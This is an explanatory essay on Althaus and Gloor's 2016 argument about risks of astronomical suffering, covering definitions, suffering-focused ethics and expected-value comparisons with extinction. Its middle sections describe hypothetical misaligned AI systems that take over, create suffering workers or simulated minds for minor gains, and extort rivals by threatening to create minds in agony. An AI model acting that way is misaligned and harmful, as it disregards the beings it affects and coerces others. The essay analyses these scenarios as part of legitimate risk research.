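# Althaus and Gloor's 2016 case for reducing risks of astronomical suffering

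## The essay and its definition of a suffering risk

In the 2016 essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that the long-term future could contain suffering on a vast scale. They call a danger of this kind a suffering risk, or s-risk. They argue that people who think about the long-term future tend to overlook this possibility, and that preventing it is a plausible priority on many moral views, including views that also value happiness. The danger they stress most is space colonization, whether by humans or by AI systems with unintended goals. They recommend working on how good the future will be as well as on whether there will be one.

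The Foundational Research Institute published the essay in September 2016. The institute was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Volunteers started the institute in July 2013, according to the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, as it is now called. For years it operated as a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation. It changed its name in March 2020, citing a new strategy of building a research community around s-risks (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It has been an independent charity in London since the end of 2021.

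Althaus and Gloor were writing for people who already accepted what is now called longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual reasoning is that if civilization lasts and spreads to other stars, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so a small change in how the future goes could matter to more lives than anything one does for people alive today. These readers mostly discussed existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the plainest case, but the definition also covers a civilization that survives and stays forever far below what it could have become.

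### Tomasik's precedent and the companion piece

In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), which he kept expanding until late 2013, Tomasik listed ways in which settling space could multiply suffering, from wild animals on new planets to simulated minds. He estimated a probability of about 70 percent that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced, without counting happiness. He was unsure whether the net effect would be more suffering or less, partly because aliens might settle the same region if humans did not. To illustrate, he assumed that compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens, and that there was an even chance of compassionate values losing control of the process. On those assumptions, human colonization was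 the better option only if the chance of aliens coming instead was above 75 percent.

Tomasik concluded that people who fear this future should bargain with those who want to settle space instead of trying to stop them. He reasoned that the supporters of colonization will go on developing the technology and end up holding most of the power, so outright opposition has only a tiny chance of complete success. He thought a bargain that lets colonization go ahead with stronger safeguards against suffering has a much better chance of partial success. He resisted this conclusion at first, and credits the researcher Carl Shulman with changing his mind. Althaus and Gloor keep both the bargain and the advice to improve the future instead of fighting over whether it happens. They sound more hopeful than Tomasik when they grant that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation,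 if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. Tomasik's 70 percent concerns only suffering, so both claims can be true.

Gloor had set out the moral groundwork in a companion piece, *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, published on 26 August 2016. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness, though most of them allow that other things matter too. Gloor defends these views with four intuitions, and thinks any one of them can justify a special concern for suffering.

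He begins with a traveler who can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to an inhabited one and help a thousand miserable beings live happily. Many people would help the miserable ones first, which suggests that creating happy beings is less pressing than helping those who exist. Then he offers the reader a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Someone who refuses the torture seems to think that no amount of happiness could make up for it. In the next case, a temple full of monks in perfect meditative calm is about to collapse, and pressing a button would fill their last ten minutes with euphoria. Pressing it seems kind but hardly urgent, whereas nobody would be indifferent to turning a thousand people's mild pain into agony. Finally, goods other than relief from suffering seem to have diminishing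 returns. Few people feel that a population of ten billion perfectly happy beings ought to be made a billion times larger at a lower quality of life, yet one more tormented being seems just as bad however many there are already.

Not everybody shares these intuitions. Gloor concedes that some people would take the torture bargain, though he doubts that being willing to accept it for themselves entitles them to impose it on others. He also notes that the philosopher Jeff McMahan has defended a symmetrical view of happiness and suffering, and that Hilary Greaves has pointed to paradoxes in the idea that adding a happy life is morally neutral. The later essay relies on the companion piece only for its strongest conclusion, that people with suffering-focused values should address s-risks before extinction risks. For everyone else, which should come first depends on how much happiness they think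 it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering.

### The complaint about existential risk

Althaus and Gloor call Bostrom's definition "unfortunate" because it covers both a lifeless universe and a universe full of misery, although many value systems would rank the misery as far worse. Many people made the problem worse by writing "existential risk" when they meant extinction. The essay cites the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website in September 2016 described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". People could work on existential risk in that sense without considering what life would be like for the survivors.

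Althaus and Gloor distinguish s-risks from existential risks by imagining an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. They count the event as an s-risk because the number of unhappy beings is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. It is not an existential risk, because intelligent life has survived and achieved nearly everything it could have, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. In a footnote, they admit that some potential has been wasted in a weak sense, since the 10^25 beings could have been happy too. But that would have raised the number of happy beings by only one part in ten billion, which is hardly a drastic difference.

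The example works only if "potential" means something like the total good that a civilization achieves, with happy lives able to make up for miserable ones. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, instead treats s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's own definition because they curtail potential. Baumann (2017) compares the two readings in *S-risk FAQ*. If only a future without severe suffering counts as fulfilled potential, then every s-risk is an existential risk. If potential can include suffering, the categories only overlap. An empty universe is then an existential risk only, uncontrolled AI can be both, and a thriving civilization whose computers contain suffering subroutines (parts of a larger process that themselves suffer) is an s-risk only.

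The institute itself wavered on whether s-risks are existential risks. Max Daniel, then its executive director, gave a talk in Boston titled *S-risks* (2017), with a subtitle that called them the worst existential risks. He used two measures that Bostrom had proposed: scope (how many individuals a risk affects) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each of them). Extinction would take everything valuable from all future human generations, while an s-risk could affect sentient life (life able to feel) across the universe and would add things worse than nothing. A passage that Daniel or his colleagues revised in June 2019 allows that some s-risks may not be existential risks. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters were full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled, and the s-risk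 would then not be an existential risk. The dispute about classification is therefore largely a moral one about what can make up for suffering.

### Two definitions of an s-risk

The essay's definition of an s-risk has changed since 2017. When Baumann first published his FAQ that year, he quoted the essay as defining s-risks by absolute scale, as events that would bring about astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel used nearly the same words in his talk, but added "severe" before "suffering". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, also wrote of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

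The essay now defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that people's actions can influence. Otherwise, if the universe contained enormous suffering that nobody on Earth could ever affect, any suffering people could affect would look trivial by comparison.

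The page lists its last edit as August 2019, but it names its publisher as the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name the group adopted only in March 2020, so someone changed the text after the listed date. A bibliography entry that lists the essay as Althaus and Gloor (2019) has an older summary, with "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the page now has "cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, cites the revised wording but under the original year, as "Althaus and Gloor 2016".

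An example shows how much the change matters. Let all the suffering on Earth so far be one unit. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe containing a billion units, and that people today can influence that chance. The expected suffering is then ten million units. Suppose also that humanity settles the galaxy and nearly everyone lives very well, but the population is so large that its headaches and disappointments add up to a thousand units. The happy galaxy is an s-risk by the early wording (without Daniel's "severe"), because it contains a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has seen. It is not an s-risk by the revised wording, because a thousand units is only a hundredth of one percent of the expected ten million.

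The group wanted to exclude cases like this. Calling a near-utopia with the occasional headache an s-risk had put readers off, because the label seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent that whole future. Another worry was that s-risks in general would start to look unimportant if they included events that even strongly suffering-focused people would not prioritize.

The revised wording has its own problems. If the chance of the catastrophe in the example fell from 1 percent to one in ten million, the expected suffering from it would drop to a hundred units, and the galaxy of headaches would become an s-risk although nothing about it had changed. When the group announced the new definition, one reader asked about a terrible event that is almost certain to happen. Expected future suffering already includes such an event, so its occurrence adds almost nothing to the expectation, even though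 it should count as an s-risk. The sensible fix is to compare the world with the event to the world without it.

Even the essay's own illustration becomes uncertain, because whether 10^25 unhappy beings are significant depends on how many unhappy beings one should expect, and the essay gives no figure. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a population of 10^35 will be miserable throughout, the expected number of unhappy beings is 10^30, and 10^25 is 1/100,000 of that.

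Gloor wrote in 2023 that the comparison with expected future suffering ensures that s-risks are always a top priority for suffering-focused longtermists, assuming that people can do enough about them. He took the comparison to weigh the size of an event by its probability. On that reading he is nearly right, because anyone who wants to minimize expected suffering has to take seriously an event that makes up a large share of it. But the definition ensures this by including only events that already matter. It is still unclear whether anything meets the definition, and the revised wording makes this harder to show. Someone arguing that an AI indifferent to suffering poses an s-risk originally had to show that it could cause an enormous amount of suffering. The revised wording, as Gloor reads it, also requires them to show that this outcome is probable enough to make up a significant share of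 all the suffering one can expect to influence.

Daniel's talk had kept these questions separate. He rejected the argument that because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. A risk's probability, its tractability (how much additional effort can reduce it) and its neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it) also matter, he said. The revised definition includes probability, but tractability and neglectedness must still be argued separately. It also assumes that one should multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A person who distrusts tiny chances of vast harms could accept the definition, care only about suffering, and still choose to help animals on today's farms.

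Both definitions remain in use. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, adopts the absolute one and counts mixed futures as s-risks if they contain vast severe suffering.

### The argument in outline

The essay's case has the same shape under either definition. It needs a moral premise, that preventing suffering on this scale matters a great deal, which Althaus and Gloor think many value systems share. To this they add four claims about the world, and conclude that reducing s-risks is a plausible priority:

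1. **Vast suffering is possible.** Space colonization could bring far more minds into existence than have ever lived, and whoever or whatever controls it may not care whether they suffer.
2. **It is likelier than people think.** People flinch from horrible possibilities and do not know many of the ways in which they could come about. Each of those ways may be improbable, while the chance that at least one of them happens is fairly high.
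3. **It can be reduced.** A future with vast happiness and little suffering requires great control over events. Steering away from the worst outcomes may require less.
4. **Few are trying.** Althaus and Gloor knew of no organization besides their own that had made s-risks its main focus, and they expected that some of the easiest ways of reducing them were still untried.

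## How vast suffering could arise

Althaus and Gloor describe four ways vast suffering could arise. An AI could build workers that suffer because suffering makes them slightly more useful. It could simulate Earth's past for science, including all the misery. Space colonization could multiply these problems and others. And one side in a conflict could threaten to create suffering minds to extort the other.

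The essay has only a few lines on each of its four routes. Sotala and Gloor went into more detail a year later. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted s-risks by why the suffering occurs. He calls an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else, agential if somebody causes it on purpose, and natural if it happens without any powerful agent, as with wild animals. None of the essay's four routes is natural. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks because nobody has found life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear.

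### Suffering as a by-product

Suppose a misaligned AI has gained enough power to reshape a planet, and its goal has nothing to do with suffering, such as proving as many theorems as possible. It would need mines, factories and computers, and robots and programs to run them. If robots that feel pain took slightly better care of themselves than robots that don't, an AI indifferent to suffering would not weigh the pain against that benefit. Althaus and Gloor therefore expect such an AI to accept suffering for "even the slightest benefit" to its goals.

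This could happen only if the workers can feel and pain does something for them that an unfeeling damage signal couldn't do as efficiently. In defense of the idea that pain is useful, Sotala and Gloor point out that evolution produced it, which suggests that it might be the simplest way to guide behavior. This is weak evidence because evolution works by small changes to existing animals. It shows that such changes could produce pain, but an engineer starting afresh has more options.

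Sotala and Gloor also borrow a hypothesis from the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative and positive emotions serve different functions. Fear makes an animal flee, while joy makes it play and explore, which builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI running a command economy would want its workers to avoid damage, but might not want them to build up resources of their own. The workers could then feel plenty of distress and hardly any joy. Sotala and Gloor say only that this would follow if the hypothesis were true. They also stress that the number of suffering workers depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, an AI would be less likely to create suffering by accident.

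An AI could cause vast suffering without being indifferent to everyone. Sotala and Gloor describe one that cares about humans but ignores all other minds, including its own subroutines. They also describe a utilitarian AI that dislikes suffering but is in a hurry to settle space. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in doing so loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might launch robots that suffer rather than take time to design robots that don't.

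Market competition could also produce vast suffering without any AI taking over. Bostrom has imagined an economy of uploaded human minds in which anxious or unhappy workers are the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploaded workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on a lucky match between what is profitable and what feels good.

An AI might run simulations to gain information. For example, it might want to know how often evolution produces intelligent life, to estimate its chances of meeting a rival civilization. If it simulated the history of life in full, it would recreate all the hunger, disease and predation. It might also simulate people to study their psychology and delete them afterwards. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mindcrime". The danger depends on whether simulations of feeling creatures also feel, and on whether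 the AI needs to simulate them in that much detail. This need is doubtful for simulations of evolution, since estimating how often intelligence evolves may not require modeling the inner life of every animal.

People could run such simulations for fun. Players of today's video games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. Sotala and Gloor point out that if future characters could feel, a popular game might contain far more victims than players. Baumann counts this suffering as incidental too, because it would be a side effect of the players' entertainment.

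Space colonization would mainly multiply suffering from other sources. Almost anyone with large ambitions has a reason to attempt it, because most of the matter and energy within reach is in space. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a trillion of the minds around a single star suffered, ten trillion minds would be suffering, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

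Settlers could also bring animals. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, discusses making Mars habitable for plants and animals, and sending microbes to seed life on other planets. Baumann classes the resulting suffering as incidental, although the same suffering on an unsettled planet would count as natural. The effects of colonization depend on what settlers take with them, and a civilization that had learned to make minds without suffering could spread that ability too.

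### Suffering created on purpose

Threats work differently, because the suffering is useful only if somebody cares about it. Suppose two AI systems compete for the same stars, and only one of them cares about suffering. The other can threaten to create a trillion minds in agony unless its rival gives up territory. If the rival gives in at once, perhaps nobody suffers. If the rival refuses, the extortionist may carry out the threat to protect its credibility. The extortionist may also create some victims in advance to prove that it can.

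Extortion requires an extortionist that can commit itself to carrying out a threat even against its own interests, and a target that believes it will. An extortionist has little to gain from threatening a target known for never giving in, though it might misjudge the target. If more of those in power cared about suffering, they would create fewer suffering workers and simulations, but they would also be better targets for extortion. Baumann classes harm from threats as agential, along with harm from sadism, hatred and vengeance, even when the extortionist has no desire to be cruel.

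Open war is a related danger. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that space colonies would evolve into different species, live too far apart to share a government, and have weapons powerful enough to destroy one another. Torres concluded that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war between them, and that humanity should therefore delay colonization as long as possible. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher replied that isolated colonies with separate resources would have less to fight about than people crowded together on Earth.

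### Whether many unlikely routes add up

Althaus and Gloor expect readers to find these scenarios speculative. They answer that creating powerful agents with alien values and no compassion could lead to vast suffering "through some way or another", and that only one of the ways has to happen. They cite a 1993 study by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who found that people often judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, even though it must be at least as likely.

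The logic is sound, but the result depends heavily on how the routes are related. As an illustration with invented numbers, if ten independent routes each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that none happens is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. If the routes either all happen or all fail to happen, the total stays at 2 percent. All ten might also depend on the same two preconditions, for example that digital minds can suffer and that whoever controls the future doesn't care. If each precondition independently has a 50 percent chance, both hold only a quarter of the time, and the 18 percent falls to about 4.6 percent.

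That last figure assumes that each route has a 2 percent chance once the preconditions hold. If the 2 percent already allows for the chance that they don't hold, discounting again would count that chance twice. Each route would then have an 8 percent chance in the cases where both preconditions hold, and the total would be about 14 percent. Anyone using the argument therefore has to say whether the estimate for each route already allows for the preconditions.

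The routes share some preconditions but not all. Suffering workers and simulations both require digital minds that can feel, while wild animals on other planets don't. Threats require a compassionate target, so they are more likely in futures where an indifferent AI has not taken over. That partly offsets the overlap between the other routes. The number of routes is also somewhat arbitrary, because a single scenario can be split into five versions, each of which has only a share of the original probability.

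Baumann warns that examples that come easily to mind can seem more representative than they are. He thinks the scenarios he lists might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest still unknown. That possibility is a reason not to put the total risk at zero, but it doesn't help us estimate the risk.

People who have considered how likely s-risks are disagree widely. Sotala and Gloor conclude that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in effective altruism, guesses that they are much less likely than extinction, but adds that the lack of research makes it hard to know. Althaus and Gloor say that the combined probability "may be fairly high". Baumann, in his FAQ, now on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering, says only that it may be "non-negligible". The many-routes argument supports Baumann's weaker claim. Supporting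 "fairly high" would require estimates for the individual routes and for their overlap, and nobody has produced credible ones.

### The precedents of evolution and factory farming

Althaus and Gloor claim that natural history supports their case only "weakly", which seems right. Evolution favors whatever reproduces, regardless of how it feels, and has filled the world with hungry, diseased and hunted animals. This shows that a process can produce suffering on a large scale without anything aiming at it.

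The analogy is a weaker guide to what an AI would do. Animals have to learn and survive on their own, whereas an AI could control its machines centrally or give them narrow tools that feel nothing. It could also redesign a mind from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving from good states to better ones without ever suffering. Tomasik says in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* that he remains very confused about whether this could work. Even if it could, he doubts that our robot descendants would adopt it out of altruism, though they might still adopt it if it used fewer resources.

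Baumann's preferred precedent is factory farming. It is closer to the incidental routes, because the people involved know what they are doing and most of them would probably prefer the animals not to suffer, if it cost nothing. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humans slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. They also quote a more optimistic writer named West, who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and will give up factory farming out of the same laziness if meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than meat from animals. But West admits that efficiency could favor suffering in other cases. Factory farming shows that people will tolerate enormous suffering for a modest saving, but not that suffering will be the cheap option in an economy run by computers.

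### Whether indifferent processes would also create happy minds

If an AI doesn't care how its workers feel, it has no more reason to make them miserable than to make them happy. Althaus and Gloor concede in their tenth footnote that many of their scenarios could also produce "happy subroutines". They reply that anyone who gives even somewhat more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness is more likely to find that the bad outweighs the good. They add that human values are complex, so there are probably fewer ways to arrange matter into something people would value highly than into something that suffers badly.

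They illustrate the second reply with a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical brain that forms by chance from random particles and soon falls apart. Many people would not much care whether such a brain felt intense happiness for a few seconds, because the experience would not be part of a life or fulfill anyone's wishes, but they might still be troubled if it were in agony.

Neither reply shows that indifferent processes would create more suffering than happiness. The reply about moral weight does not work for someone who gives the two equal weight. The example of the brain also depends on values, because a person who thinks that pleasure is good wherever it occurs will count the happy brain in full. Counting arrangements of matter reveals little about probability, because an AI would choose arrangements that served its goals rather than pick them at random, and no one knows whether these would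 tend to involve suffering. The happy minds would not remove the s-risk, however, since they could at most make up for the suffering.

Shulman made the case for symmetry more precise in the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagined hedonium, computer hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium, its counterpart for pain. He expected the two to be equally efficient unless there was reason to think otherwise. If he is right, a civilization with even a slight preference for pleasure over pain could tip the overall balance toward happiness by devoting some of its resources to hedonium. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but they note that the same technology would give extortionists a very efficient way to carry out threats.

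Knutsson (2017) objects that comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain may be meaningless. He imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and measuring them in "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could answer without knowing what a unit of each was, and he thinks units of pleasure and pain are no clearer. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but Knutsson replies that a machine could be built to register a great many tiny differences without suffering especially badly. He adds that Shulman compares only the energy needed to run the hardware, although the hardware for one could be cheaper or easier to build than the hardware for the other.

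Magnus Vinding raises a related doubt in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (2022). On some views, pleasure is relief from want and can't go beyond perfect contentment, so no pleasure can be as extreme as the worst agony.

Knutsson's criticism is a problem for anyone who wants to add up pleasure and pain, including people who expect pain to outweigh pleasure. Even if Shulman is right about hardware designed to produce as much feeling as possible, we can infer little from his claim about an indifferent AI's workers, whose feelings would be a side effect of doing their jobs.

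### Whether digital minds can exist and suffer

Most of the scenarios require computers that can feel. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about such computers in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare (how well or badly things can go for them).

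The median participant gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median for creation by 2030 was 20 percent, rising to 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. For 2040, the median was about 50 percent among digital-minds researchers and 15 percent among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

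Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, their median estimate was that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and a trillion humans within ten. A minority expected this to take centuries or never happen.

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey were divided on how well digital minds would fare. The survey asked for the expected balance of welfare ten years after the first digital mind, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20 percent expected a negative balance. Optimists thought that developers might design minds to be happy, or that happy minds would work and sell better. Pessimists feared painful training, monotonous work and owners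 who saw the minds as tools. An s-risk would still be possible even if the overall balance were positive.

People might also cause vast suffering without noticing it. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes a future in which society wrongly dismisses billions or trillions of sentient AI systems as mere machines and works them without rest. Ordinary companies and customers would then cause the harm, without any misaligned AI.

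Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimated how many digital minds there will be, counting AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. He left open whether they feel anything. His median estimates, based on likely demand for different products, are about 4.8 million in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 874 million in 2045. These estimates are extremely uncertain, and the upper end of his range for 2035 is 20 billion. Even that is fewer than the number of animals people kill for food each year, and Baumann considers factory farming too small to be an s-risk.

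In Shiller's median case, most of these minds are virtual friends, assistants and game characters. But the average across all his scenarios depends mostly on a few unlikely ones with huge populations. The minds that contribute most to that average are participants in simulations and replacements for office workers, which resemble two of the groups Althaus and Gloor worried about in 2016.

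## Weighing future suffering against future happiness

A future with vast suffering could also contain vast happiness, so the scenarios alone do not settle whether humanity's survival would be good. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few win a utopia that almost everyone would welcome. Others contain great happiness along with some serious suffering, as in Omelas, Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The worst contain more suffering than has ever existed. Whether to buy depends on what the tickets contain on average and on what they call the buyer's normative exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

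Their test can be written as a formula. Let H be the happiness one expects if humanity survives, S the suffering one expects, and N the exchange rate, meaning the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The units are such that extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally when N is 1. If extinction leaves an empty universe, survival is worth H − N × S, which is positive only if

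H/S > N

Suppose future happiness (H) is 100 and future suffering (S) is 1. Someone with an exchange rate of 1 values survival at 99, someone with a rate of 10 values it at 90, and someone with a rate of 1,000 values it at −900. They agree about what will happen and differ only in their values. For anyone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering, no ratio of H to S is high enough to make survival worthwhile.

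Althaus and Gloor expect H/S to be above one, and "plausibly quite a bit larger than that", so by their estimate preventing extinction passes the test at N = 1. Reducing s-risks could still be a better use of effort, depending on how much each kind of work can achieve.

The average can be high even when most tickets are bad. If one ticket in a hundred holds 9,900 units of happiness and each of the other ninety-nine holds one unit of suffering, the average ticket has 99 units of happiness and 0.99 of suffering. H/S is then 100, even though 99 percent of the tickets are bad. Althaus and Gloor suspect the real lottery is lopsided in this way. They write in a footnote that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios.

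Someone who maximizes expected value at N = 1 would still buy the ticket. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew argues that people who accept the longtermists' ethics should use a decision theory that can give extra weight to worse outcomes. He shows that such theories sometimes favor hastening extinction. In the ticket example, a cautious buyer who treats the 1 percent chance of utopia as if it were one in 10,000 would value a ticket at slightly less than zero (0.99 − 0.9999). Enough caution can therefore lead even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally to refuse the ticket.

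### Why optimists may overestimate the ratio

Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Optimists usually reason that nearly everybody wants more happiness and less suffering, and that technology has made human lives better so far. Althaus and Gloor reply that good values don't guarantee good outcomes, and that technology has made things worse for farmed animals.

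Althaus and Gloor also suspect that optimists are biased. Optimism bias leads people to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the likelihood and severity of bad ones. Through wishful thinking, people judge a scenario more probable because they want it to happen. Working toward a utopia is also inspiring, while thinking about enormous suffering every day is depressing. Preventing extinction appeals to people's wish to protect themselves and their families, but the victims of an s-risk may be strange or very small minds that arouse little empathy.

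These biases are plausible, but Althaus and Gloor have no measurements of them among people who forecast the far future, so nobody can say how large a correction to make. People who study s-risks may be biased too. Gloor acknowledged in 2023 that he had started with a class of outcomes that would be terrible by his values and then looked for ways they might happen. He noted that this approach invites confirmation bias about how likely and severe the outcomes are.

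The argument from model uncertainty, the possibility that one's whole picture of the future is wrong, is easier to test. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a future with a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and gives the remaining 1 percent to a future with a million units of each. Expected happiness is still a million, but expected suffering rises from 1 to about 10,000, so the ratio of happiness to suffering falls from a million to about 100. To keep the ratio even at 500,000, the person would have to put the chance of the second future at about one in a million, which is far more confidence than anyone can justify about events so far away.

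This argument refutes the extreme figure but not a more moderate optimism. At a ratio of 100, people with exchange rates of 1 or 10 still favor survival, so the correction matters only to those whose rate is between 100 and a million. This kind of doubt also can't bring the ratio below one, because the second future contains as much happiness as suffering. A ratio below one would require giving substantial weight to futures with more suffering than happiness.

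### What would happen without humanity

The formula assumes that the universe stays empty if humanity dies out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz question this in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They conclude that preventing extinction looks good on most views that judge actions by their consequences, although its value is close to neutral on some views.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first asked whether the future would be good or bad if humanity spread today's world through space, and got no clear answer. Their model gave a positive value when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but a negative one when they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight. They rely more on the argument that whoever controls the future may share the values people today would hold after careful reflection, or may care about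 something unrelated, but is unlikely to want precisely what those people would find terrible. They therefore expect future agents to put far more resources into deliberately creating happiness than suffering, and think this happiness could outweigh the suffering that arises as a side effect.

They then consider who else might settle space. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after humans were gone, or aliens could take over the region that humans would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the values of such beings to be further from human values, and so to lead to a worse mix of happiness and suffering. If p is the probability that others settle the region, and H′ and S′ are the happiness and suffering they would cause, the value of human survival becomes

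(H − N × S) − p × (H′ − N × S′)

In an invented example, H is still 100 and S is still 1, and the others would create 50 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. With an exchange rate of 1,000, human colonization is worth −900 and colonization by the others is worth −2,950. If p is 50 percent, extinction has an expected value of −1,475, so survival is better by 575. If p is only 20 percent, extinction has an expected value of −590, so survival is worse by 310. The same consideration makes survival less valuable to an optimist with an exchange rate of 1, whose valuation falls from 99 to 75.5 when p is 50 percent. Tomasik reached his threshold of 75 percent for aliens through the same kind of comparison, but left out happiness.

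The cause of extinction matters too. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself, so this kind of extinction would not prevent colonization. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even people who are very skeptical about preventing other kinds of extinction should see work against such an AI as positive.

Another common argument for survival is that later generations will know more and can decide not to settle space if it would be bad. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, doubts that option value helps the argument much, because the people with the power to end a bad future would probably have good lives and those who suffered would probably be powerless.

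Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, and illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. They give equal odds to a suffering-focused view and a more balanced one, and to good and indifferent rulers. On the suffering-focused view, colonization is worth −10 under good rulers and −100 under indifferent ones. On the balanced view, it is worth 100 and −5. The average of the four is −3.75. If good rulers can call off colonization when it would be bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, but the −100 stays because indifferent rulers would go ahead anyway.

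### DiGiovanni's reply

DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021 that the case for preventing extinction is much less secure than they suggest. His moral objection starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003. It compares two worlds. In the first, everyone is extremely happy and never suffers. In the second, more people than the first world contains live in unrelieved agony, alongside an enormous crowd whose lives are barely worth living. If enough happiness can always make up for suffering, the second world is better as long as the crowd is big enough. DiGiovanni finds this very hard to accept.

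A higher exchange rate does not avoid the problem. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, the crowd only has to be a thousand times larger. DiGiovanni therefore favors views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On such views there is no finite N, and a future with even a small share of extreme suffering is worse than an empty universe.

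One objection to these views is that if happiness can make up for a headache but never for torture, then somewhere between the two a tiny increase in pain must make an enormous moral difference. DiGiovanni replies that the objection's step-by-step reasoning has the same structure as arguments for staking everything on tiny chances of vast rewards, which are also hard to accept. He thinks the puzzles of population ethics justify considerable uncertainty. That uncertainty supports giving suffering-focused views serious weight, but it doesn't show that they are right.

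He also disputes the factual claims. He notes that for someone who already thinks human colonization would be bad, the prospect of other colonizers favors human survival only if they would be more than 1/p times as bad as humans, where p is the chance that they will come. If that chance is 20 percent, they would have to be more than five times as bad. Even this threshold is generous to the case for survival, because a species that took millions of years to evolve, or aliens who arrived later still, would reach less of the universe. DiGiovanni also thinks, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If so, preventing AI from replacing humanity would not clearly reduce suffering.

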